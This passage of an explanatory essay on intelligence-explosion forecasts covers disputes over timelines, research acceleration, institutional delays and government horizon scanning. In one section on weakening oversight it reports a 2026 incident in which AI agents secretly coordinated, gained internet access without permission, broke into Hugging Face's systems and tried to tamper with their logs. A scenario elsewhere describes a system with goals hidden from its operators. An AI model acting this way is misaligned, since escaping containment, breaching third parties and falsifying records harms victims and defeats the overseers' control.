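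As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had removed any of the supposed obstacles in the meantime. Developers had used more data and compute, and the models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step. Small improvements of this kind can look like a new ability. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will do so 90 percent of the time.

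The Epoch AI essay gives an older example of the same mistake. In 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne assumed that computers could take over a task only if programmers could plan for every contingency. Generative AI, which learns from huge amounts of data, overturned that assumption. What AI can't do now has been a poor guide to what it won't be able to do in a few years.

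But this record doesn't show that every missing ability will arrive in the same way. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. In his response to critics of recursive self-improvement, he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work, yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030. The two views are compatible if automated researchers can find the abilities that scale alone has not provided. Kokotajlo similarly expects that models' need for large amounts of data to learn anything will disappear fairly quickly once AI has taken over the research.

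Automated research can give AI the missing ability to learn on the job only if AI can do that research without it. If good research depends on learning from months of experience on a project, the ability has to come first. Neither side has shown whether it does. AI already does a growing share of research tasks without learning on the job, which favours Kokotajlo and Patel, but people still set the direction of the work.

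Judgement over long projects raises the same problem. Todd describes a common argument that an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months, so the length of tasks it can complete would grow faster and faster. A reader who commented on the article no longer believes this, because junior developers who can complete a feature in several weeks are not automatically as good as senior developers at leading a years-long project. If the same is true of AI, each increase in task length may require new skills, and the current trend would steepen less than some forecasts assume.

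The evidence so far comes mostly from clean tasks. AI companies have concentrated on coding, where a computer can quickly check the result, and Wiblin thinks some long and messy parts of AI research could lag behind coding by many years. METR's rule of thumb is that a model that succeeds at half of a set of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle third, so a company would still need people to do the tasks the model never completes. Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting.

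### Who has seen what

Some of the disagreement must come from unequal access to evidence. METR's staff saw internal data at Anthropic that outsiders can't examine, and Kokotajlo's group moved its dates largely because it trusted their conclusions. Someone who trusted METR less could reasonably have moved their dates less. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss why AI companies hold the data that would settle the questions about a software-driven explosion, and the case for making that data public.

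But inside knowledge doesn't always lead to early dates. Erdil, who works at a leading AI company, expects later dates than Kokotajlo, who doesn't. Staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also be getting different impressions, since METR found a large acceleration at Anthropic, while Google DeepMind had measured no significant acceleration of its own. People with the same evidence also disagree. Erdil and Matthew Barnett were on the same research team at Epoch AI, but *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025) put Erdil's timelines at about three times the length of Barnett's. Barnett thought his own timelines might be about three times as long as those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

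New evidence does not always narrow disagreement between informed people. Suppose one person gives an early intelligence explosion a 10 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent. They then see a result that is three times as likely if an early explosion is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to 25 percent and the second to 75 percent. Both have responded correctly, but their estimates are now 50 percentage points apart instead of 40.

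#### Companies and universities

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) looked at how views differ between workplaces. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five were at other technology companies or non-profits. The 14 main questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether interviewees expected an intelligence explosion, what evidence would show that one was starting, and what risks it would bring.

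Most of the researchers imagined AI starting as a coding assistant and gradually taking over whole research projects, but they disagreed about whether anything would prevent this. Those at the companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, while the academics were more divided, and several thought AI would need a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance. In 15 of the interviews, people distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

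Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of self-improvement, although 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth for technical reasons, most often a shortage of compute. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. For the interviews, Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion fairly broadly, as exponential growth in capabilities that eventually needs no human help. Someone could expect such growth and still doubt that years of progress would ever happen in months.

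Interviewees attributed the split partly to company researchers knowing more and partly to academics having a social reason to stay quiet. People at the companies said they had watched progress closely and seen earlier objections fail one after another. Their leaders also encouraged them to talk about recursive self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where people remember decades of broken promises about AI and anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

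The other explanation is that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, and that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Both explanations are plausible, and interviews can't distinguish between them. It would help to know whether researchers change their minds after moving from a university to a company or held the same views before.

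The split rests on a small and unusual sample. The comparison between current company researchers and academics involves 16 people. Field and colleagues found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the group had probably thought about the subject much more than most AI researchers. They used Claude to sort people's positions into categories, and only one person identified the themes in the transcripts. The study is good evidence of the reasons people give, but weak evidence of how common each view is.

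Access to evidence may become more unequal. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer about what companies would do with AI that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep it for their own use, and only a fifth expected them to release it. The usual reasons for keeping it were that a release would help competitors and that the chips would be more useful for the company's own research. Others said that companies need revenue too badly to hold back their best models.

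Agreed milestones might narrow the dispute, and most of the interviewees could name one. A company researcher was watching for a METR time horizon of 40 hours and thought it might take five more doublings, which would mean spring 2027 if each took four months, as the researcher assumed. METR's test can't properly measure tasks that long, but in 2026 Todd estimated from other test scores that Claude Mythos had already reached about 40 hours, roughly a year earlier than the researcher expected. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts were still more than a decade apart that November.

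## Would the world change as fast as the AI did?

Even if Kokotajlo and Erdil settled their disagreement about when AI will be able to do certain kinds of work, we would not know how soon medicine, industry or government would change. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three beliefs that often go together: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Someone can accept the first two and doubt the third. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, and a superintelligent system would still need someone to approve its drugs and build its factories.

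### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They first compare human research effort, which grows by at most 4 percent a year, with AI research effort, which they estimated in March 2025 was growing at least 25-fold a year.

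The second figure combines two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, and the supply of chips to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Together, the trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year, even if none became smarter. That is an increase of 2,400 percent a year, 600 times the human rate.

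This growth has little effect on technology while AI does only a small part of the world's research. It starts to matter at parity, when AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could come much sooner.

To work out how much research a century in a decade would take, they use Jones's equation for technology as a whole, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Making progress ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research effort. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year just to keep up the new pace. Over ten years, the total increase is

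21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

These values give an r of only about 0.31, so ideas get harder to find much faster than in the estimates for AI software. But the argument doesn't depend on technology accelerating itself, because AI supplies the extra researchers. It doesn't depend on a software-driven explosion either. The table shows the yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for the decade after parity, with and without such an explosion.

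| Source of growth | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Compute for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Even the conservative case gives far more than the required 620-fold increase, and they calculate that it would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress. (A later passage calls the conservative increase ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their own table.)

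Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments. To account for this, the calculation gives thinking 70 percent of the weight in research and holds the physical inputs fixed. The required increase is then about 7,400-fold, rounded up to 10,000-fold. The increase in the conservative case is still a thousand times larger than that.

### Weak points in the calculation

The comparison of growth rates isn't quite fair, because it counts better chips and algorithms as growth in AI research effort but leaves out the better tools that human researchers get every year. The trends also may not continue. Many technologies, such as genome sequencing, became cheaper very quickly for a while and then more slowly. The trends depend on each other too, so if algorithms stopped improving, investors would probably buy fewer chips.

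These objections weaken the argument less than they might seem to. A 10,000-fold increase over ten years requires growth of only 2.5-fold a year, a tenth of the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse measured. Growth in AI research effort could therefore slow greatly and still produce a century of progress in a decade, as long as AI reaches parity and the equation holds.

Parity is harder to establish. In 2025 the evidence for it came mostly from benchmarks, such as science questions, programming contests and short machine-learning tasks. AI has since gone far beyond those results, but its judgment still lags behind its coding. Parity also requires AI to do almost all of the thinking in every field, including chemistry and medicine, so companies could automate AI research long before AI reached parity.

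The equation assumes that thinking can replace laboratory work fairly easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse in effect set the elasticity of substitution between the two at 1, which puts no limit on the speed-up. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights stay the same, even unlimited thinking would raise the total research input only 3.3-fold, enough for about 25 years' worth of technological progress in ten years. They took the 70 percent weight on thinking from spending data but assumed the elasticity.

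They also tried a version, suggested by Trammell, in which each extra researcher helps much less as the number of researchers grows. Ten million times the research effort then makes technology advance about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that a century of technological progress in a decade is then no longer a clear result.

They reply that AI would get much more out of each experiment. If laboratories were scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the best experiments and analysing the data. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. The *TasteVal* result provides some support from AI research, but AI research is unusually easy to simulate because its experiments already run on computers.

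They add that progress doesn't have to be equally fast in every field. A century's worth could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and computational biology, even if medicine stood still. The headline figure could still hold in that case, but it would mean something different for most people. In 2026, AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics without any large effect on employment or economic output.

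#### Robots and factories

Robots could eventually remove the shortage of physical labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. Because the robot can work about five times as many hours, its work is worth $250,000 a year. After running costs of perhaps $25,000 a year, it pays for itself in under six months. At those returns, investors would put a lot of money into building more robots.

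Factories would still take time to build. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them were doing so at any given time, their number would double about every two and a half years. That is very fast for an economy, but it amounts to a 16-fold increase in a decade, compared with the 512-fold improvement in software over 17 months in the earlier worked example. General-purpose robots in 2025 were about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person", and people would have to build the first robots, so growth would be even slower at the start.

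Planning rules could add delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a single country that waived them would soon have most of the world's industry. That gives every government a strong incentive to allow rapid construction, though voters might not accept it.

### The case for slower effects

Institutions can delay a technology that already works. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Even if AI had designed the vaccine in an afternoon, the wait between the trial results and the meeting would have been no shorter.

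Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. They first set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

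Narayanan and Kapoor have since tested the idea on software engineering, which they chose because AI is further ahead there than in any other profession. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they describe the work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Someone has to decide what to build, build it, and deliver it to its users. AI speeds up the middle layer, but they argue that greater ability alone won't automate the other two.

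In September 2026, Narayanan said that many people had expected a year earlier that software output would explode once AI wrote nearly all of the code. He said many companies had since more or less reached that point, but they were releasing software only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were any better off. He also pointed to worse code, programs that were harder to maintain, and burnout.

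Anthropic's figures fit the same pattern, since its engineers' output of code has risen far more than the pace at which its models improve.

Narayanan expects this to continue even if AI takes over every research task that someone can specify. People would do the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He also warns that more output from each researcher may not speed up progress overall. By most measures, science as a whole has slowed down while individual scientists have become more productive. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models may have similar ideas.

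The software evidence is good for AI that does the middle layer, but weaker for AI that could also decide what to build and see the product through to its users. Narayanan acknowledges that the precedent is no guarantee. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

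His position has moved somewhat away from what the word "normal" suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and say that adapting to it will take dramatic institutional change. They reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle, a view they associate with company leaders who predict a century of progress within a few years.

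Like Kapoor and colleagues, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that human brains and institutional timetables would not speed up much. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that slow institutions will hold back AI's effects, while MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that institutions will fall behind. Each could be right about different technologies. For example, a new drug can't reach patients until a regulator approves it, but a cyberattack can happen without approval.

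### Dangers that don't need an explosion

Smith says almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down before it causes an intelligence explosion. He increasingly doubts that these are the right questions. He worries most about a biological attack, which could happen without an intelligence explosion.

Smith (2026), in *Here's how we're all going to die*, imagines one angry teenager in 2029 who sets out to cause a pandemic with the help of an AI model. Someone has removed the model's safeguards, and it is not among the best of its time. A few years of ordinary progress would be enough to produce such a model, so preventing an intelligence explosion would not prevent the attack.

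Better AI would also help defenders design vaccines and detect outbreaks. But Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, argue that defence is harder in biology than in computing. Programmers can repair code until it is very hard to attack, but nobody understands the human body well enough to do the same. Society therefore also has to stop people from making biological weapons. Smith and Naam think defenders should plan for what AI will be able to do by the time a defence is ready, rather than what it can do today.

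Some biologists dispute the danger. Smith and Naam answer that experts have repeatedly underestimated AI in their own fields. In October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but AI proved it within weeks. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, the median expert expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test in 2030, but it had already matched one by April 2025. These cases are a good reason to distrust confident reassurance. They are weaker evidence that a catastrophic weapon is close, because a pathogen has to work in the physical world and can't be checked by computer the way a proof can.

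Smith's argument shows that governments shouldn't wait for signs of an explosion before they prepare for misuse. The speed of progress still matters, because a faster pace raises the level of AI that defenders have to plan for. Suppose a defence takes five years to build. At today's pace, it has to withstand AI with five more years of progress. If progress becomes ten times as fast after two years, it has to withstand the equivalent of 32 years of progress at today's pace. An explosion would also create dangers unrelated to a teenager misusing an old model.

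### Three harms that come with speed

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades, but they also expect it to increase the risks in three ways.

#### Less time to adapt

AI's abilities could grow faster than society can respond, and the speed may help attackers more than defenders. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

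As a made-up example, suppose that a virus and its vaccine each take a year to design, that the virus then spreads widely in two months, and that the vaccine takes another year to reach people. If AI made design instant, the virus would take two months instead of 14 and the vaccine 12 months instead of 24, so the threat would become seven times as fast and the defence only twice as fast. In computer security, Chan and colleagues think defence might keep pace with attack because both are mostly digital, though organisations' slow procedures could still hold defenders back. The order of discoveries also matters, because models capable of dangerous biology could arrive before adequate safeguards.

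The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe protect people from a technology that has to pass through factories, regulators and customers, but they also slow the response to a technology that doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course.

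Chan and colleagues give several reasons there might be more time than this. AI could become superhuman in a few areas, such as mathematics and computer security, long before it becomes superhuman in general. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for specialised materials would still take time. AI might also speed up safety research and help governments respond. The first possibility resembles what has happened in 2026, but the extra time helps only if people use it to prepare.

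#### Weaker human oversight

As AI takes over AI research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. AI systems cannot yet reliably supervise other AI systems. A system with the wrong goals could corrupt the development of its successors or escape the environment meant to contain it.

Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents computer-security tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This happened without an intelligence explosion, so containment can already fail. If AI progressed ten times as fast, it would advance by another five years' worth of progress during a six-month investigation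 of such a failure.

Narayanan shares this concern even though he doubts that an explosion is near. He thinks the human bottleneck is valuable because it gives people enough points of contact with the process to stay in control. A fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people, would remove that protection. This could happen before AI transformed the economy, because the loss of oversight would occur inside the company.

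#### Fewer checks on power

Rival states, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the others. An intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research into a decisive one. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to influence important officials. In the longer run, automating government work would reduce how many people a would-be dictator needs to cooperate.

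The spread of AI could preserve some of these checks, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and progress in areas that favour defence could even make relations between states more stable. But delays in that spread matter more when progress is faster. A rival six months behind the leader lacks six months' worth of progress at today's pace, but would lack five years' worth if the leader's progress became ten times as fast. A state that expected such a gap might threaten or attack the leader before the gap opened.

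## Why is it treated as a horizon-scanning problem for policy?

Governments have to prepare for these dangers without an agreed probability or date for an intelligence explosion. They already have methods for planning under that kind of uncertainty, called foresight, and most foresight work starts with horizon scanning.

### How governments scan the horizon

Horizon scanning means looking systematically for early signs of developments that policy may have to address before they are certain. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, written for British officials, uses a definition from a 2013 review that covers threats and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". Scanners look for weak signals, which are new or surprising developments that seem like background noise until someone connects them with others. Examples might include a company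 that stops hiring junior programmers or a research paper in which AI agents improve a single step of model training.

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the Government Office for Science, sets out a simple horizon-scanning routine. A team recruits scanners from different backgrounds, chooses sources, collects short reports, analyses them and writes up the results. Ten scanners who each write a page a week produce 60 reports in six weeks. The team then places each development on a grid of likelihood against impact and picks perhaps four to eight for the final report. The office advises including some that seem unlikely but would have a large impact, and a sceptic would class an intelligence explosion as one of these.

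Forecasters, by contrast, usually project past trends forward. The Government Office for Science warns that this depends on a fixed view of how the system works, so forecasts become less reliable over long periods as the system changes. An intelligence explosion would be such a change. Forecasters who assume that AI research will continue at its present pace are therefore also assuming that there will be no explosion.

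Foresight teams therefore ask what could happen and what they would do about it, without trying to settle on a date. The OECD's *Futures & Foresight*, a guide from the international organisation of mostly rich countries, also rules out using probabilities to judge whether a signal will "come true". Its advice is to choose signals that challenge what an organisation believes. (The British grid does include a rough likelihood, so official practice varies.)

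The next step is to write scenarios, which are consistent stories about different futures, and test a policy against each one. Officials can also choose indicators, measurements that would show which scenario the world is moving towards, and build an early-warning system from them.

These methods often fail to influence decisions. According to the OECD, governments still plan mainly from forecasts, and good foresight goes unused because senior officials don't support it or dislike uncertainty. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, which draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, also reports that early signals are hard to interpret. This is a particularly serious problem for AI research, where the same signal can fit an intelligence explosion or ordinary progress.

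### Exercises that include an explosion

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings, that range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The centre started with 25 factors that could affect policy and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times as fast.

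Nine such questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The Centre for Future Generations discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten scenarios, and revised them with 20 outside experts. It considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take every possibility seriously.

The threefold question can also serve as a rough indicator of how far the world is from that scenario. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI currently speeds up progress at Anthropic about 1.7-fold, although the two figures measure somewhat different things and Anthropic is only one company.

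The British government did a similar exercise for the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Officials worked with the AI Security Institute and outside experts on six uncertainties, including AI's capability, its security and cooperation between countries. They developed the first version in 2023, using five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

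In the fifth of the new scenarios, called Take-Off, automated AI research sets off rapid recursive improvement. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States controls access to them, close allies get limited access several months later, and the public has to wait several months more. Safety is neglected because of race pressures, and the leading system has goals hidden from its operators. In the two slowest scenarios, AI speeds up AI research but never fully automates it.

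The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for the scenarios and leaves out any British government response, so that departments can test their own policies in each scenario. A drug regulator, for example, might find that its staffing plan works in the slow scenarios but fails in Take-Off, where AI compresses decades of scientific discoveries into years. The regulator could then decide in advance how it would respond and what it would measure to know when to act.

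The office intends its scenarios to be "stretching", but its fastest one, Take-Off, is now slower than a prominent forecast. The AI Futures Project gives AI a good chance of matching top experts at virtually everything before 2028, at least a year earlier than in Take-Off. That forecast may well be wrong, but a set of scenarios that includes nothing as fast doesn't test policies against the full range of informed opinion.

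Part of the problem is how long scenarios take to produce. The British government developed its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. The Centre for Future Generations spent eight months on its own and acknowledges that one or two months of AI news can substantially change which paths are likely.

### The argument from lead time

The case for preparing now is that the warning may be short, hard to see and easy to misread. If governments could count on a long, clear warning, they could leave most of the work until it came, even with high stakes and disputed odds.

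Chan and colleagues make this case, and Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the co-authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton. Their involvement matters mainly because some of them can see evidence that governments can't.

AI companies use new systems internally before they release them, so Chan and colleagues think a lot of AI research could become automated without anyone outside noticing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists internal productivity figures, logs of code changes and analyses of the research process as the most informative records, all of which belong to the companies. Much of what outsiders know comes from researchers at those companies, who have an incentive to emphasise how much AI is doing. Outsiders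 learned more from METR's assessment of Anthropic, although it was heavily redacted.

Even full access might not make the signs clear. The same review points out that keeping progress at its present pace may require more automation, in which case increased automation wouldn't mean that a takeoff was near. This explanation would fit the steady trend at Google DeepMind.

Meanwhile, legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, according to Chan and colleagues. AI might speed up some of that work, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

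In the earlier worked example, the tenfold speed-up happened about 17 months after AI took over all the research. Work on a safeguard that takes three years to build would have to start about 19 months before that takeover for the safeguard to be ready by the time of the speed-up.

Waiting for proof would leave even less time. In that example, accelerating progress is hard to tell from steady progress until about month 11, and a government that waited until then would have about six months left before the tenfold speed-up. If progress were fading instead, it would have plenty of time to build the safeguard after the warning.

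So the argument for acting before there is clear evidence of an explosion is strong for measures that take years, such as passing a new law, building a secure data centre or training an inspectorate. It is weak for measures that take weeks. Governments might be able to wait for clear evidence before issuing an emergency order, provided someone has drafted it beforehand.

### The evidence dilemma

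*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most widely supported official statement of this problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Over 100 experts helped to produce the report, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected when harm occurs.

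The report makes no policy recommendations and discusses AI research automation cautiously. It relies partly on a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024, about three times as fast. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters.

When the forecasters were asked to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18 percent. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts' initial estimate was already higher. If so, most of the superforecasters' doubt is about what would follow from automation, because they thought a threefold acceleration unlikely even with AI that good at research.

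Bengio and colleagues also use four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel. The speed of passenger aircraft rose for three decades and then levelled off around 1960, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible. In the accelerating one, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work by 2030, partly because AI increasingly contributes to its own development.

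They conclude that policymakers risk both underestimating abilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances that may have little practical effect. They consider it essential to have contingency plans for several scenarios.

The report is itself an example of the dilemma it describes. It covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could beat people at two-hour AI research tasks but did worse than people at eight-hour ones. It found "minimal empirical understanding" of the feedback from automated research. METR's assessment of Anthropic provided some of that understanding eleven months after the cut-off, so governments that relied on an annual review would have been using outdated evidence.

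### What to do at 20 percent and at 50 percent

People who disagree about the odds can still agree on some measures. A measure is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of an explosion times the loss it would prevent. Someone who puts the probability at 20 percent, near the top of Erdil's range, should accept a cost of up to a fifth of that loss, and someone at 50 percent, a little below Kokotajlo, should accept up to half, so both should support any measure that costs less than a fifth.

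Dividing a measure's cost by the loss it would avert gives the lowest probability at which the measure pays for itself. The table uses made-up numbers and sets the total loss from an explosion nobody prepared for at 100.

| Measure | Cost | Loss it would avert | Lowest probability at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports from AI companies | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| A rehearsed emergency plan | 1 | 10 | 10% |
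| An immediate pause in AI development | 30 | 75 | 40% |

The reports and the emergency plan are worth their cost at both 20 and 50 percent, and only the case for the pause depends on which estimate is right. At 8 percent, the plan would not be worth its cost either, so a low cost does not automatically justify a measure.

Some measures are useful even without an intelligence explosion. Suppose extra vaccine capacity costs 5 and would avert a loss of 10 if there is an explosion and 4 if there isn't, since pandemics can happen in either case. If the probability of an explosion is 20 percent, the capacity's expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4, or 5.2, just above its cost. If officials counted only the benefit in an explosion, the expected value would be 2 and they would reject the measure. Scenario exercises can identify measures like this without probabilities, by showing that they help in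 several futures.

A government can also prepare a costly measure without using it yet. Suppose that getting ready to pause costs 2, that a warning comes in time in half of the cases where an explosion is on its way, and that a false alarm sets off a pause in 10 percent of the cases where it isn't. The net benefit of each choice is then:

| Choice | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now | −15 | 7.5 |
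| Prepare, and pause if a warning comes | 0.1 | 7.75 |

For the person who puts the probability at 20 percent, pausing now is a bad idea and preparing roughly breaks even. For the person who puts it at 50 percent, both are worthwhile and almost equally good. These results depend on how often the warning comes in time. If it did so in only 40 percent of cases, preparing would not be worthwhile at 20 percent, and pausing now would be clearly better than preparing at 50 percent. Both people therefore have a reason to seek better information from inside the companies.

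The comparison assumes that people agree about the stakes, and often they don't. Someone who counts human extinction among the possible outcomes might estimate the loss as a hundred times larger, and the pause would then be worthwhile at a probability of only 0.4 percent. But the harm from a pause is uncertain too. It could delay medical cures, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favoured. People who roughly agree on the stakes can support cheap, reversible measures even if they disagree about the probability, but they would still be divided over an immediate pause.

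### Objections to planning for it

Planning for a possible explosion could take attention away from harm that AI is already doing. The *International AI Safety Report* shows some sign of this. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They say it complements broader assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, and it still covers present harms such as fraud and cyberattacks. The scope of one report is weak evidence that governments are neglecting present harms, but officials' time is limited. The worry applies more to plans that would be useful only in an explosion than to measures that also reduce present harms.

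Another worry is that warnings could encourage the race they are meant to prevent. If a government hears that the first country to automate AI research may gain a decisive lead, it might decide to hurry. The Centre for Future Generations made a similar assumption in its scenarios, which allow an AI arms race only if AI research is automated. It thought governments would probably not make AI a national security priority unless research gains were compounding.

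Official silence would not remove the incentive to race, because the leading companies openly say they aim to automate AI research, and foreign governments can read those statements as easily as any official report. But governments can influence whether a warning emphasises the prize for coming first or the danger of losing control, which would threaten the winner as well. A warning about lost control gives rivals some reason to cooperate, though it may not be enough.

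False alarms could also make people stop listening. In the example above, someone who starts with a probability of 20 percent should expect eight of every 18 alarms to be false. Forecasts with dates are especially likely to lose people's trust, because everyone can see when the date passes. Scenarios avoid this by not giving probabilities, but they are much harder to prove wrong, so a foresight team may never learn that its judgement was poor. Governments could reduce the damage by matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that a false alarm led to an extra inspection instead of a national emergency.

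Careful warnings can also lose their caveats when other people repeat them. Chan and colleagues wrote that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. Olson first reported them as saying that self-improving models "will create" one, and explained only later in the article that they considered it far from certain. If no explosion happens, readers may wrongly remember Chan and colleagues as having predicted one.

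Finally, "horizon" may be the wrong word, because AI already helps to build better AI and the earliest forecasts for automating AI research are for 2027. The British definition of horizon scanning covers developments beyond the Parliamentary term, which can last five years, and the Government Office for Science suggests looking 10 or 20 years ahead, or more. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* covers possible disruptions between 2030 and 2050. A department could treat the subject as distant and leave it to a foresight team with no power to act.

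This objection is right about recursive self-improvement, which is under way and which governments can measure now. It is less convincing about an intelligence explosion, because nobody has shown that progress will keep accelerating. Scenarios are still useful for deciding what to do if an explosion begins, but finding out whether one is beginning requires regular data from the companies, as well as officials with the authority to respond to it.

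## What are governments and companies watching for, and what could they do?

To tell whether an intelligence explosion is beginning, governments would need to know how much AI research is being done by AI systems, whether progress is speeding up as a result, and whether people can still check the work. AI companies hold most of this information and publish only some of it. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached a warning threshold it had set for itself.

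### What the indicators would reveal

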